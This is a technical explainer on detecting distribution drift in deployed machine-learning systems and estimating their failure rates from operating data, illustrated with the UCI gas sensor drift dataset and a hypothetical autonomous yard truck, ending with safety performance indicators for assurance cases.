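A rule with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm has a 1 per cent chance of detecting the new alloy. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites earlier research for the same limit, which is that only a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), is detectable without correct answers.

In practice, concept drift often changes the inputs too, as it does with the ageing gas sensor. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that P(X | Y) stays fixed, which lets it detect changes in class frequencies from inputs alone. The inputs cannot confirm that assumption, so an engineer has to justify it by other means.

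### Sixteen gas sensors over three years

The best-known record of real sensor drift comes from the University of California San Diego, where Alexander Vergara and colleagues exposed 16 metal-oxide sensors to six gases. The electrical resistance of such a sensor changes when gas reaches its heated surface. *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes each measurement as 50 seconds of clean dry air, 100 seconds of gas, then 200 seconds of clean air. The team reduced each measurement to 128 numbers, eight per sensor. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012), they made 13,910 measurements over 36 months, ending in February 2011, and divided them into ten chronological batches.

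The repository lists accuracies between 98.9 and 100 per cent for classifiers identifying the gas when the training and test measurements came from the same batch. *Chemical gas sensor drift compensation using classifier ensembles* (2012), the team's original paper, reports that drift degraded the classifiers over the three years. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 85 to 89 per cent for classifiers trained on nine batches and tested on the tenth.

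Even that test is easier than real service, because for most test batches the training data include later measurements. A plant can train only on past data. In *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift*, Schaller, Kruse and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize tests that mix data from all periods. They train on early batches and test on later ones.

The gases measured also changed from batch to batch. Batch 1 contains 74 measurements of toluene, batch 2 has five, batches 3 to 5 have none, and batch 6 has 467. A test that compared the readings in batches 1 and 4 could therefore raise an alarm even if every sensor worked perfectly. *Wasserstein Distance Learns Domain Invariant Feature Representations for Drift Compensation of E-Nose* reports that the last batch followed five months without power, during which the sensors became irreversibly contaminated. The experiment used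 a small chamber with dry air and a constant flow, whereas a detector on a factory wall also has to cope with humidity, dust and mixtures of gases.

### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test compares recent data with a reference sample. The reference should be the data that support the assurance case, such as the readings from the acceptance trials. If engineers compare each week only with the week before, a slow drift may never produce a difference large enough to detect.

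The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one quantity at a time. For every possible value x, it takes the share of each sample at or below x and finds the largest gap between these shares:

D = max |F_reference(x) − F_recent(x)|

At the 5 per cent level, the alarm rule for samples of n and m readings is

D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

With 1,000 reference readings and 200 recent ones, the limit on the gap is 0.105. If 30 per cent of the reference readings but 42 per cent of the recent ones lie below 40 units, the gap is 0.12 and the test raises an alarm. When nothing has changed, a single test gives a false alarm at most about 5 per cent of the time, provided the readings are independent. Readings taken a second apart are rarely independent, because one warm afternoon can shift thousands of them together.

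With large samples, the test can detect changes far too small to matter. The limit drops to 0.006, for example, when there are 100,000 readings on each side. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* describes a case from supply-chain forecasting in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the readings of all sensors together, so it can also detect a change in how they vary with each other. It uses a similarity k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical measurements and close to 0 for distant ones:

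MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

a and a′ come from the reference sample, and b and b′ from the recent one. If both samples have the same distribution, measurements are on average as similar across the samples as within them, so the result is near zero. To set the alarm limit, a computer shuffles all the measurements into two random groups, recalculates MMD, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. It raises an alarm if the real value exceeds 95 per cent of the shuffled ones. This again limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent for one test.

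*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on American income data with 14 columns. When the ages in the data shifted, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90 per cent of the affected days. MMD with its default σ rarely did, probably because a change in one column has little effect on distances across all 14.

Singh also tested the population stability index, which is popular in banking. It sorts readings into bins and adds up (p − q) × ln(p / q), where p and q are the two samples' shares in each bin. The usual alarm limit of 0.2 is a rule of thumb and does not guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. When there was no drift, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18, so the limit makes sense only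 for larger samples.

### Fifty sensors tested every day

A plant with 50 sensors that tests each one daily at the 5 per cent level should expect

50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day

or more than 900 a year. If the sensors vary independently, at least one false alarm occurs on 92 per cent of days (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Staff would soon stop investigating.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 50 sensors tested daily, testing each at 0.05 / 50, or 0.1 per cent, keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 per cent a day. Keeping that chance at or below 5 per cent for the whole year means dividing 0.05 by 18,250, the number of tests in a year.

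Stricter tests need more data. Suppose each sensor gives one independent reading a day with a known normal spread, and a fault shifts the average reading by one standard deviation. The last column shows how many days of faulty readings a test needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fault.

| Level of each test | False alarms from 50 sensors | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 a day | 8 |
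| 0.1% | One every 20 days | 18 |
| 0.00027% | 5% chance of any in a year | 31 |

A fault half as large takes four times as long, so the strictest test would need about four months.

Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the published counts are identical with and without it, so they provide no evidence about its effect.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeating an ordinary statistical test after every new reading. The false-alarm rate soon exceeded the intended 10 per cent. Correcting for the repetition lowered the rate but made the test slower than necessary to detect drift, because each test shares most of its data with the one before, yet the correction treats each as a new chance of error. Sequential methods avoid this unnecessary delay by carrying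 evidence forward from one reading to the next.

### Carrying evidence forward

The oldest of these methods in common use is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, from 1954. For each reading, let z be its distance above the normal average in standard deviations. The chart keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

A CUSUM chart raises an alarm when its running total S_t exceeds a limit h. The allowance k, which is subtracted from each reading, is usually half the shift that engineers want to detect. With k = 0.5, readings of 1.2, 0.3, 1.6 and 0.9, none of them remarkable alone, take the total from 0 to 0.7, 0.5, 1.6 and then 2.0.

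The false-alarm guarantee is an average run length, the average number of readings before a false alarm. With h = 5 and normally distributed, independent readings, it is about 940, and the chart detects a rise of one standard deviation after about 10 readings. Fifty sensors read daily would produce a false alarm every 19 days on average. Raising h to 8 reduces this to about one a year but lengthens the detection delay from 10 days to 16. Adding a second chart to detect falls would double the false alarms. These figures depend on knowing the normal average and spread, and an error in either can greatly change the run length.

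ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs no fixed normal value. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it for people who cannot guess in advance how fast things will change. It keeps a window of n recent values between 0 and 1, such as a record of right and wrong answers, and tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than

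ε = √( ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) )

where n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the parts, it signals a change and drops the older data. While the average stays constant, the chance of a false signal is at most δ at each step. With 800 older and 200 newer values and a δ of 5 per cent, an error rate would have to rise by 19 percentage points. With ten times as much data, 6.5 points would be enough. Because the guarantee covers a single step, false alarms can still build up over months.

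A conformal test martingale gives a guarantee for the whole life of the system. It uses the ranking idea behind conformal prediction:

1. A score measures how strange each new case is, for example how far the model's prediction was from the correct value.
2. The p-value is the share of all scores so far that are at least as high as the newest, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
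3. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that p-values will be small. One betting rule in Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiplies the money by 1.5 − p.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when the money reaches a limit c.

If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the money stays level on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then gives

P(the money ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

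With a limit of 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent, however long the monitor runs. To keep that 5 per cent bound across fifty sensors together, each would need a limit of 1,000. In the most favourable case, a run of very strange readings with p-values of 0.02, the higher limit would delay the alarm from the eighth reading to the 18th.

The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure detection. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, martingales reliably detected sharp changes but missed many slow ones. They also failed when the change was present from the first day, because data that are uniformly bad are still exchangeable. After a change has lasted a while, the new state becomes normal and the evidence of change can shrink. Gradual drift, such as a gas sensor aging over three years, is therefore close to the worst case for this method.

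No drift detector is best on every dataset. On one sensor dataset in *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* (2026), ADWIN missed 56 per cent of drift events and raised 190 false alarms. SCSD missed only 2 per cent but raised 1,650 false alarms, and on other data it missed nearly all drift events.

### Harmful and harmless change

A night shift changes the pictures from a yard, but the person detector may work just as well in the dark. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should sound only when the model's errors increase by more than an agreed tolerance. Their method calculates an upper limit U for the error rate in the acceptance data and a lower limit L_t for the average error rate in service, and raises an alarm when

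L_t > U + tolerance

L_t comes from a confidence sequence, a type of confidence limit that stays valid no matter how often someone checks it. Whatever form the drift takes, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, a preset value.

Suppose a detector made errors on 3 per cent of 1,000 test pictures. Adding a margin of 2.5 percentage points for chance and a tolerance of 5 points gives an alarm level of 10.5 per cent.

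Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits. They blurred the digits, drew zigzags over them, or moved and distorted them. The last change looked the least serious, but it was the only one that consistently caused an alarm. In a second test on small photographs, with a tolerance of 5 points, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

The average in service covers everything since the start, which can delay an alarm badly. If the detector in the example runs at 3 per cent for 300 days and then jumps to 20 per cent, the average takes another 237 days to reach 10.5 per cent. To reduce this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas propose starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm.

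WATCH, a method by Prinster and colleagues, combines two martingales, one based only on the inputs and the other on the model's errors. When the inputs change, the error-based martingale gives more weight to the reference cases that resemble the new ones, so a mild change causes no alarm. If both martingales react, the inputs have probably moved too far from the reference data for reweighting to work. If only the error-based one reacts, concept drift is the likely cause.

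On medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients after 500 cases. The model's prediction ranges still contained the true value at least 90 per cent of the time. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not. For concept drift, they measured how many cases passed between the change and the alarm, averaged over 200 runs.

| Data | WATCH, 1% chance of ever a false alarm | Error tracking, same limit | WATCH, 20,000 cases between false alarms | Error tracking, same limit |
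|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times faster than error tracking (the methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas) under the strict guarantee, but most of that lead disappeared when an occasional false alarm was acceptable. If a plant can investigate occasional false alarms, relaxing the guarantee may matter more than the choice of method. Prinster and colleagues later added a missing condition to their main theorem, but the setting of these experiments meets it.

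### When correct answers arrive late or never

All these ways of measuring harm need correct answers, which can arrive late. A foundry, for example, may learn that a casting was weak only when it breaks. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a mental-health classifier whose share of correct positive predictions fell from 78 to below 70 per cent. Monitors that did not use correct answers gave no reliable signal of the fall. A monitor that received the answers immediately detected it soon after it began. When the answers came a week late, the alarm came about a week later, and when they were delayed by months to years, the simulation ended before any alarm.

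Engineers can get some answers sooner by inspecting a random sample. Suppose someone at the freight yard checks 100 random pictures a week, and the detector is normally wrong on 3 per cent. An alarm set at seven or more errors would go off falsely in about 3 per cent of weeks. If the error rate doubled, the alarm would go off in only 39 per cent of weeks. Pooling four weeks of pictures and setting the alarm at 19 or more errors raises the chance of detecting the doubling to almost 90 per cent, with a similar rate of false alarms. The sample has to include pictures in which the detector reported nobody.

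Gas detectors are easy to check against correct answers, because a technician can feed them a known gas. At 350 seconds per measurement, the San Diego routine would take 35 minutes for all six gases.

Proxy signals can be tracked without knowing the correct answers. On the yard truck, an engineer could count how often the laser scanner finds an obstacle that the camera model misses. The San Diego array contained four sensors of each type, so a sensor that disagrees with the other three is probably faulty, although this check would miss contamination of all four. Changes in the model's predictions are also easy to record, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) warns that they do not by themselves show that performance has worsened. For example, a gas detector may report less toluene because the plant is using less.

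Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few correct answers with many guesses from a second model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error rate = rate by the guesses, all unlabelled cases + (true rate − rate by the guesses), labelled cases

Suppose the second model's guesses imply an error rate of 8 per cent on 1,500 unlabelled pictures and 9 per cent on 100 labelled ones. If the true rate on the labelled pictures is 12 per cent, the corrected estimate for the unlabelled pictures is 8 + (12 − 9) = 11 per cent. The correction removes the second model's bias on average, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even if that model's guesses are poor.

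In a test on increasingly noisy photographs, each step supplied one labelled picture and 15 unlabelled ones. The average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, a method that used only the labelled pictures raised one at about step 800, and a method that used no labels never raised one. The gain of about 40 steps is modest, and the experiment allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, far more than most plants would accept.

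Sometimes the correct answers never become available. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this situation that uses an error estimator, a second model that predicts from the input how large the first model's error will be. Such estimators are often inaccurate, so the method uses them only to flag cases where the error is probably large. Using labelled data, the designers choose a threshold for flagging and measure the share of all cases it flags wrongly. In service, the monitor subtracts this share from the share of cases flagged to estimate the share that are correctly flagged large errors. For example, if the threshold flags 10 per cent of the labelled cases, 2 percentage points of them wrongly, and later flags 25 per cent in service, the estimate has risen from 8 to 23 per cent. The monitor raises an alarm if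 the increase exceeds the margins for chance.

Across thousands of artificial changes to four datasets, this flagging method detected 83 per cent of the harmful ones, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error instead detected 67 per cent, with 41 per cent of alarms false. These results do not clearly favour either method, because each had its own definition of a harmful change, which gave 2,971 cases for flagging and 1,218 for the average. A test on American census data used one definition for both, and applied models trained on one state's 2014 data to other states and later years. Flagging detected 48 per cent of the harmful changes, with 2 per cent of its alarms false, while the average detected 1 per cent.

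The false-alarm guarantee assumes that wrong flags do not become more common in service, an assumption nobody can check without correct answers. The estimator also depends only on the input, so at the foundry with the new alloy it would give the same predictions as before and raise no alarm.

### After an alarm

An investigation of drift starts with the causes that are easiest to check. A software update may have changed the units of a reading or the image compression, and a technician can look for a dirty lens or a loose cable in minutes. Testing a gas detector with a known gas helps distinguish a sensor fault from a real change in the air. If the detector identifies the gas and measures its concentration correctly, the plant itself has probably changed.

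While the cause of the drift is unclear, the operator can narrow the ODD, for example by using a truck only in daylight if its detector has become worse at dusk.

Recalibration suits a sensor whose response has changed in a simple way. If every reading has fallen by 20 per cent, multiplying by 1.25 restores the old scale, and the model can stay as it is. Schaller and colleagues note that real drift is often less regular, and after contamination like that before the last San Diego batch, replacing the sensor may be the only safe choice.

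When the relation between inputs and answers has changed, the model needs new labelled data. Vergara and colleagues trained classifiers at different times and combined their weighted votes. The combination coped better with the drift than the methods they compared it with. Schaller and colleagues search automatically for combinations of models that can extrapolate the early drift, and report results about 16 per cent better than other models. Their approach assumes that the drift follows a pattern visible in the early data. A retrained model also needs its own approval before it replaces the old one.

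Recent data alone can be a poor basis for retraining. An engineer who retrained the San Diego classifier only on batches 3 to 5 would have had recent readings from every sensor but no examples of toluene, although batch 6 contained 467.

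## Estimating failure rates from operating data

A drift test detects only change, so a model can show no drift for a year and still fail too often. To claim that a failure rate is acceptably low, engineers have to count failures over many trials. For a safety-critical system the count is often zero, and how strongly a zero count supports the claim depends mainly on the number of trials.

### The rule of three

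Suppose the yard truck's camera model misses a person with some unknown probability p each time the truck meets someone, and that these encounters are independent. The chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

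p ≈ 3/n

The truck therefore needs 2,995 encounters without a miss to support a miss rate below one in 1,000. A single miss raises the requirement to about 4,740 encounters.

The 95 per cent refers to the reliability of the trial method, not the truck's performance. If the true miss rate were exactly one in 1,000, one trial in twenty would still record no misses.

The same bound applies to hours of operation. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the truck meets SIL 2 takes three million failure-free hours, or twelve and a half years for the fleet of fifty trucks.

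### A billion hours without a failure

Airliners must meet a far stricter target. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the rule that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the entire life of all aircraft of one type. Those aircraft may make up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the catastrophic failure rate must be no worse than about one in a billion per hour.

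With no other information, a system that has run for n hours without failure has only about a 50 per cent chance of surviving another n. Supporting a target of one failure per billion hours by testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 114,000 years, and the 3/n bound would require three times as long. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

Regulators certify airliners anyway, and the safety record supports them. Bloomfield and Rushby's explanation is that the assessors have good reasons, from the design and its verification, to believe that the software contains no critical faults. If they are 95 per cent sure of this, then after n hours of operation without a critical failure, another 10n hours without one are likely.

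Most of that confidence comes from the design evidence, and operation without failure adds a little. If the design evidence makes it 95 per cent certain that a system has no critical faults, the system has at least a 95 per cent chance of surviving any period, even if it has never been tested. After n hours without failure, its chance of surviving another n hours is at least 98.7 per cent, and its chance of surviving another 10n is at least 96.4 per cent, however often it would fail if it did have such a fault.

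The manufacturer also does not need confidence in the fleet's whole life on the first day. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might justify operating the first few aircraft for the first few months, and that failure-free operation in those months would then justify the next period.

This work is mainly about conventional software that its developers understand almost completely. Nobody could be 95 per cent sure that a person detector has no critical faults if it has missed people in tests.

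### The beta-binomial update

A prior belief can still help with a model that certainly fails sometimes, if it concerns how often the model fails. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over the possible failure rates and updates it as results arrive. For counts of successes and failures, the usual choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which acts like a record of a earlier failures and b earlier successes. After n trials with k failures it becomes

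Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with an average of (a + k) / (a + b + n)

Suppose engineers expect the yard truck's detector to miss about 5 per cent of people, and give this expectation the weight of 20 observations. They start with Beta(1, 19). In the next 100 encounters the detector misses two people, which gives Beta(3, 117). The expected miss rate is now 2.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below 5.2 per cent. Another 100 encounters without a miss give Beta(3, 217) and an expected rate of 1.4 per cent.

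The Beta(1, 1) prior treats all failure rates as equally likely. After n trials without a failure, it gives an upper bound of about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three. Beta(½, ½), another popular uninformative prior, gives an expected failure rate of 0.5 per cent after 100 such trials, half the figure from Beta(1, 1). Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions in this way. They think it "better to be candid than conservative" and recommend putting all the available information into the prior.

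### Conservative Bayesian inference

Safety assessors usually avoid specifying a complete prior distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a complete prior contains assumptions nobody has evidence for, and that these can determine the result when there are few or no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only statements they can defend, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is no higher than the engineering goal". Infinitely many prior distributions fit such a statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed.

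Let ε be the engineering goal, θ the prior confidence that the system meets it, and p the less demanding rate that the assessor wants to claim. After n clean trials, the worst case puts a good system exactly at ε and a bad one only just above p:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the yard truck, suppose the goal is one miss in 10,000 encounters and the claim is one in 1,000.

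| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean encounters needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Compared with the rule of three, strong prior evidence cuts the amount of failure-free operation required to less than a third, and weak evidence nearly doubles it. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for driverless cars. To show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a classical test needs 275 million miles without a death. The conservative method needs 69 million miles with 90 per cent prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million with 10 per cent. No number of miles without a death can support a claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer, because the prior statement provides no evidence for a lower death rate.

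Under this method, a failure greatly increases the mileage needed to support a claim. In another of the paper's examples, a car that has caused one death needs 3.88 billion miles to support a particular claim, compared with 1.15 billion under the Beta(1, 1) prior. After a death, the worst case is that a good car would almost never kill anyone, which makes the death strong evidence that the car is a bad one.

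A conservative estimate is conservative only with respect to the data used to calculate it, so it also matters whether the log records the type of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by braking unnecessarily. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor who tries to be conservative may conclude that a modest amount of failure-free driving will restore confidence. If the assessor knows which failure occurred, the same method can require about a thousand times as much driving. The required amount can even be infinite, unless the assessor has evidence that a good monitor would occasionally make both kinds of error.

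### Where the assumptions fail for learned models

All these calculations assume independent trials, a constant failure rate, unchanged software and a known mix of operating conditions, and each of these assumptions is hard to justify for learned models.

A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 3,000 pictures in five minutes, but they may all show the same man standing at the same gate, so counting each picture as a trial can overstate the evidence. Counting each encounter as one trial is better, but encounters on the same foggy morning are still not independent, because they share the fog. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier results in which small departures from independence changed the conclusion significantly. Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculate how confidence changes when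 the assessor has some doubt about independence. As the failure-free record grows, confidence first rises and then falls towards zero. A very long run without failures can mean either that the system is good or that conditions have been easy for a long time.

The failure rate may also have changed during the record. If the truck had 3,000 clean encounters spread evenly over a year, only 250 fall in the last month. Those 250 alone support a bound of 1.2 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for the full year. If soot began to build up on the lens in that month, it could have made the detector much worse without yet causing a miss.

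A software update can weaken the evidence from earlier operation. Zhao and colleagues take a car with 69 million clean miles, enough to support the claim about human drivers, and replace its software with a version that is probably no worse. If the assessor is certain of this, the new version needs no further driving. At 99 per cent certainty it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80 per cent about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from the start. This is because the assessor had strong evidence that the old version met its engineering goal, but has only a weaker belief that the new one is no worse than the old.

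A change of season has a similar effect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example that assumes 90 per cent confidence that a car is at least as safe in summer as in winter. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones.

A model's overall failure rate changes with the mix of operating conditions, even if the model is frozen and the yard itself stays the same. Suppose a detector misses one person in 10,000 in clear air and one in 50 in fog. If 1 per cent of encounters happen in fog, it misses about 3 people in 10,000 overall. In a winter with fog in 10 per cent of encounters, it misses about 21 in 10,000.

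### CUBICS

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tackle the changing mix by estimating performance separately for each set of conditions. Their method splits the ODD into situations. Rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night make eight of them. For each situation, the method keeps a count of successes r and failures s and turns it into an opinion in subjective logic, a form of probability calculus that separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence:

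- Belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- Disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- Uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty always add up to 1. With a neutral starting point, the expected success rate is the belief plus half the uncertainty, which equals the beta-binomial mean with a Beta(1, 1) prior. The test data included only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The plain success rate is therefore 0 per cent, while the opinion has a belief of 0, a disbelief of one third and an uncertainty of two thirds, giving an expected success rate of one third.

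When a failure occurs, the vehicle's situation may be uncertain. If the estimated chance of clear weather is 80 per cent and that of rain is 20 per cent, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the clear-weather count and 0.2 to the rain count. This split ignores the evidence that the failure itself provides about the weather. If the detector fails on 1 per cent of people in clear weather and 20 per cent in rain, the failure has an 83 per cent chance of having happened in rain. Adding only 0.2 to the rain count therefore underestimates the failure rate in rain and overestimates it in clear weather.

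Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates settled close to the true values. The method always received the true situation as input, so this result does not test the fractional counting.

They then used a current object detector, YOLOv12, and a public collection of driving pictures labelled with weather and time of day. These were test pictures, not records from vehicles in service. The table shows the results for people. Recall is the share of people that the detector found.

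| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure looks precise but does not show how recall changes in fog. The fog figure is based on only 22 people, and the corresponding beta distribution gives a 95 per cent probability that the true recall is between 10 and 44 per cent. Even the top of that range is far below 65 per cent, so the weakness is probably real. The evidence is weaker if several of the 22 people appeared in the same picture, because those detections may not be independent.

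CUBICS can also combine the situations into one overall opinion, weighted by how often each occurs. For people, the combined opinion has the same expected recall as the pooled count, 0.653, but 21 times the uncertainty, because it includes uncertainty about the rare situations and about how common each situation is. The separate figures are more useful to an engineer. Low recall with low uncertainty means the model needs improvement, while high uncertainty means the engineer needs to run more tests in those conditions, or exclude them from the ODD in the meantime.

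Mislabelling the conditions can badly distort the estimate for a rare situation. Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day results into the counts for snowy nights or for fog at dawn or dusk. Recall changed moderately in snow, where they had plenty of data, but even a little mislabelling visibly changed recall in fog. Under the formula, moving 1 per cent of the clear-day results (27 people found and 15 missed) into the fog count doubles expected recall in fog from 0.25 to 0.50.

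Meanwhile, the uncertainty drops from 0.083 to 0.030. Herd and colleagues state that uncertainty increases with mislabelling, and conclude that the method does not become overconfident. But under their formula, adding results to a situation can only lower its uncertainty, even if those results belong to a different situation. Engineers should therefore check the weather labels by hand for any situation with few observations.

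The choice of prior also affects estimates for rare situations. Changing the prior expectation of success from 10 to 90 per cent moved the fog estimate from 0.217 to 0.283 and left the clear-day estimate at 0.650. A realistic ODD also has many more situations than the data can cover. Five conditions with four values each make 1,024 combinations. CUBICS gives old results the same weight as new ones, so it needs a separate drift test to detect when the old results are out of date.

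### Shadow mode

Engineers need many trials to estimate a failure rate, but an unproven model should not steer a truck to collect them. They can instead run the model in shadow mode, where it processes live data but its outputs have no effect on the system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a new controller that logs the actions it would have taken while the existing controller stays in use. This stage comes after simulator tests and replays of recorded data, and before a limited release. For the yard truck, a retrained detector could process the same pictures as the approved one for several months, building its own record before anyone relies on it.

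The log records only what the model would have answered, so someone still has to determine the right answer. Comparing the two detectors will not reveal a person whom both have missed. If that person is partly hidden, a human reviewer may miss them too, and the estimated miss rate will then be too low.

For decisions such as braking, later events can sometimes show whether the decision was correct. If a monitor in shadow mode would have let the truck continue, and the truck did continue, the recording shows whether that was safe. If a safety driver braked first, the recording shows a safe outcome but not whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts use data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The driverless-car company Waymo has simulated such cases, but *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) acknowledges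 that simulations can predict only what could have happened, because people behave unpredictably. Errors in the simulator also affect any failure rate based on these reconstructions.

Shadow mode also cannot test how a model's actions affect the situations it faces next. Suppose a learned planner would steer the yard truck 20 cm closer to a row of containers than the human driver does. Because the driver keeps to the usual path, the planner's next image still comes from a safe position. If the planner were in control, it would have to plan from the worse position and might drift closer still. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives this as a reason why a planner can match recorded journeys closely and still collide or leave its route when it drives. Small deviations lead to situations that the recordings do not contain, and recorded road users cannot react to those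 deviations.

This problem is smaller for a person detector than for a planner, because the detector only interprets images. But its errors affect when the truck brakes, and workers adjust to that. They can get into the habit of stepping out in front of a truck that always stops, but only once the detector controls the brakes.

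## Updating the assurance case during operation

Suppose the yard truck's records show that the detector now misses more people at dusk than it did in spring. This finding improves safety only if someone connects it with the claim it contradicts and decides how to respond. Engineers can set up that connection before the truck enters service by giving each important claim its own safety performance indicators.

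### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity, or metric, with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. The UL 4600 standard requires developers of driverless vehicles to use SPIs. The blog post *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) proposed the definition now in the standard and explains it term by term. The metric needs a threshold because whether 1 per cent missed detections on one camera is good or bad depends on the vehicle's other sensors and its surroundings. If the metric breaks the threshold, which engineers call an SPI violation, the claim is false. A metric unrelated to any claim, such as how smoothly a car takes corners, is an ordinary performance indicator.

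SPIs for the yard truck could look like this, with invented numbers:

| Claim | Metric | Threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck stops before it touches a person | Contacts with people | None | Lagging |
| The detector reports at least 999 in 1,000 people from 8 metres or more | People whom the laser scanner finds within 8 metres before the detector reports them | At most 10 in 10,000 encounters | Leading |
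| Once the detector reports a person, the truck stops within 3.5 metres | Stopping distance from 10 km/h | At most 3.5 metres | Leading |
| The planner rarely needs the fallback | Stops triggered by the monitor | At most 5 in 100 hours | Leading |

The claim about the detector no longer covers "every person" but states a rate that an SPI can check.

Lagging SPIs count harm that has already happened, such as collisions and injuries. Leading SPIs are meant to warn of danger before anyone is hurt. Koopman (2021) lists examples such as how often a vehicle enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian, how often several sensors fail together, and how many defects maintenance inspections miss or cause. SPIs can also show whether safeguards respond to faults as planned, according to *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020).

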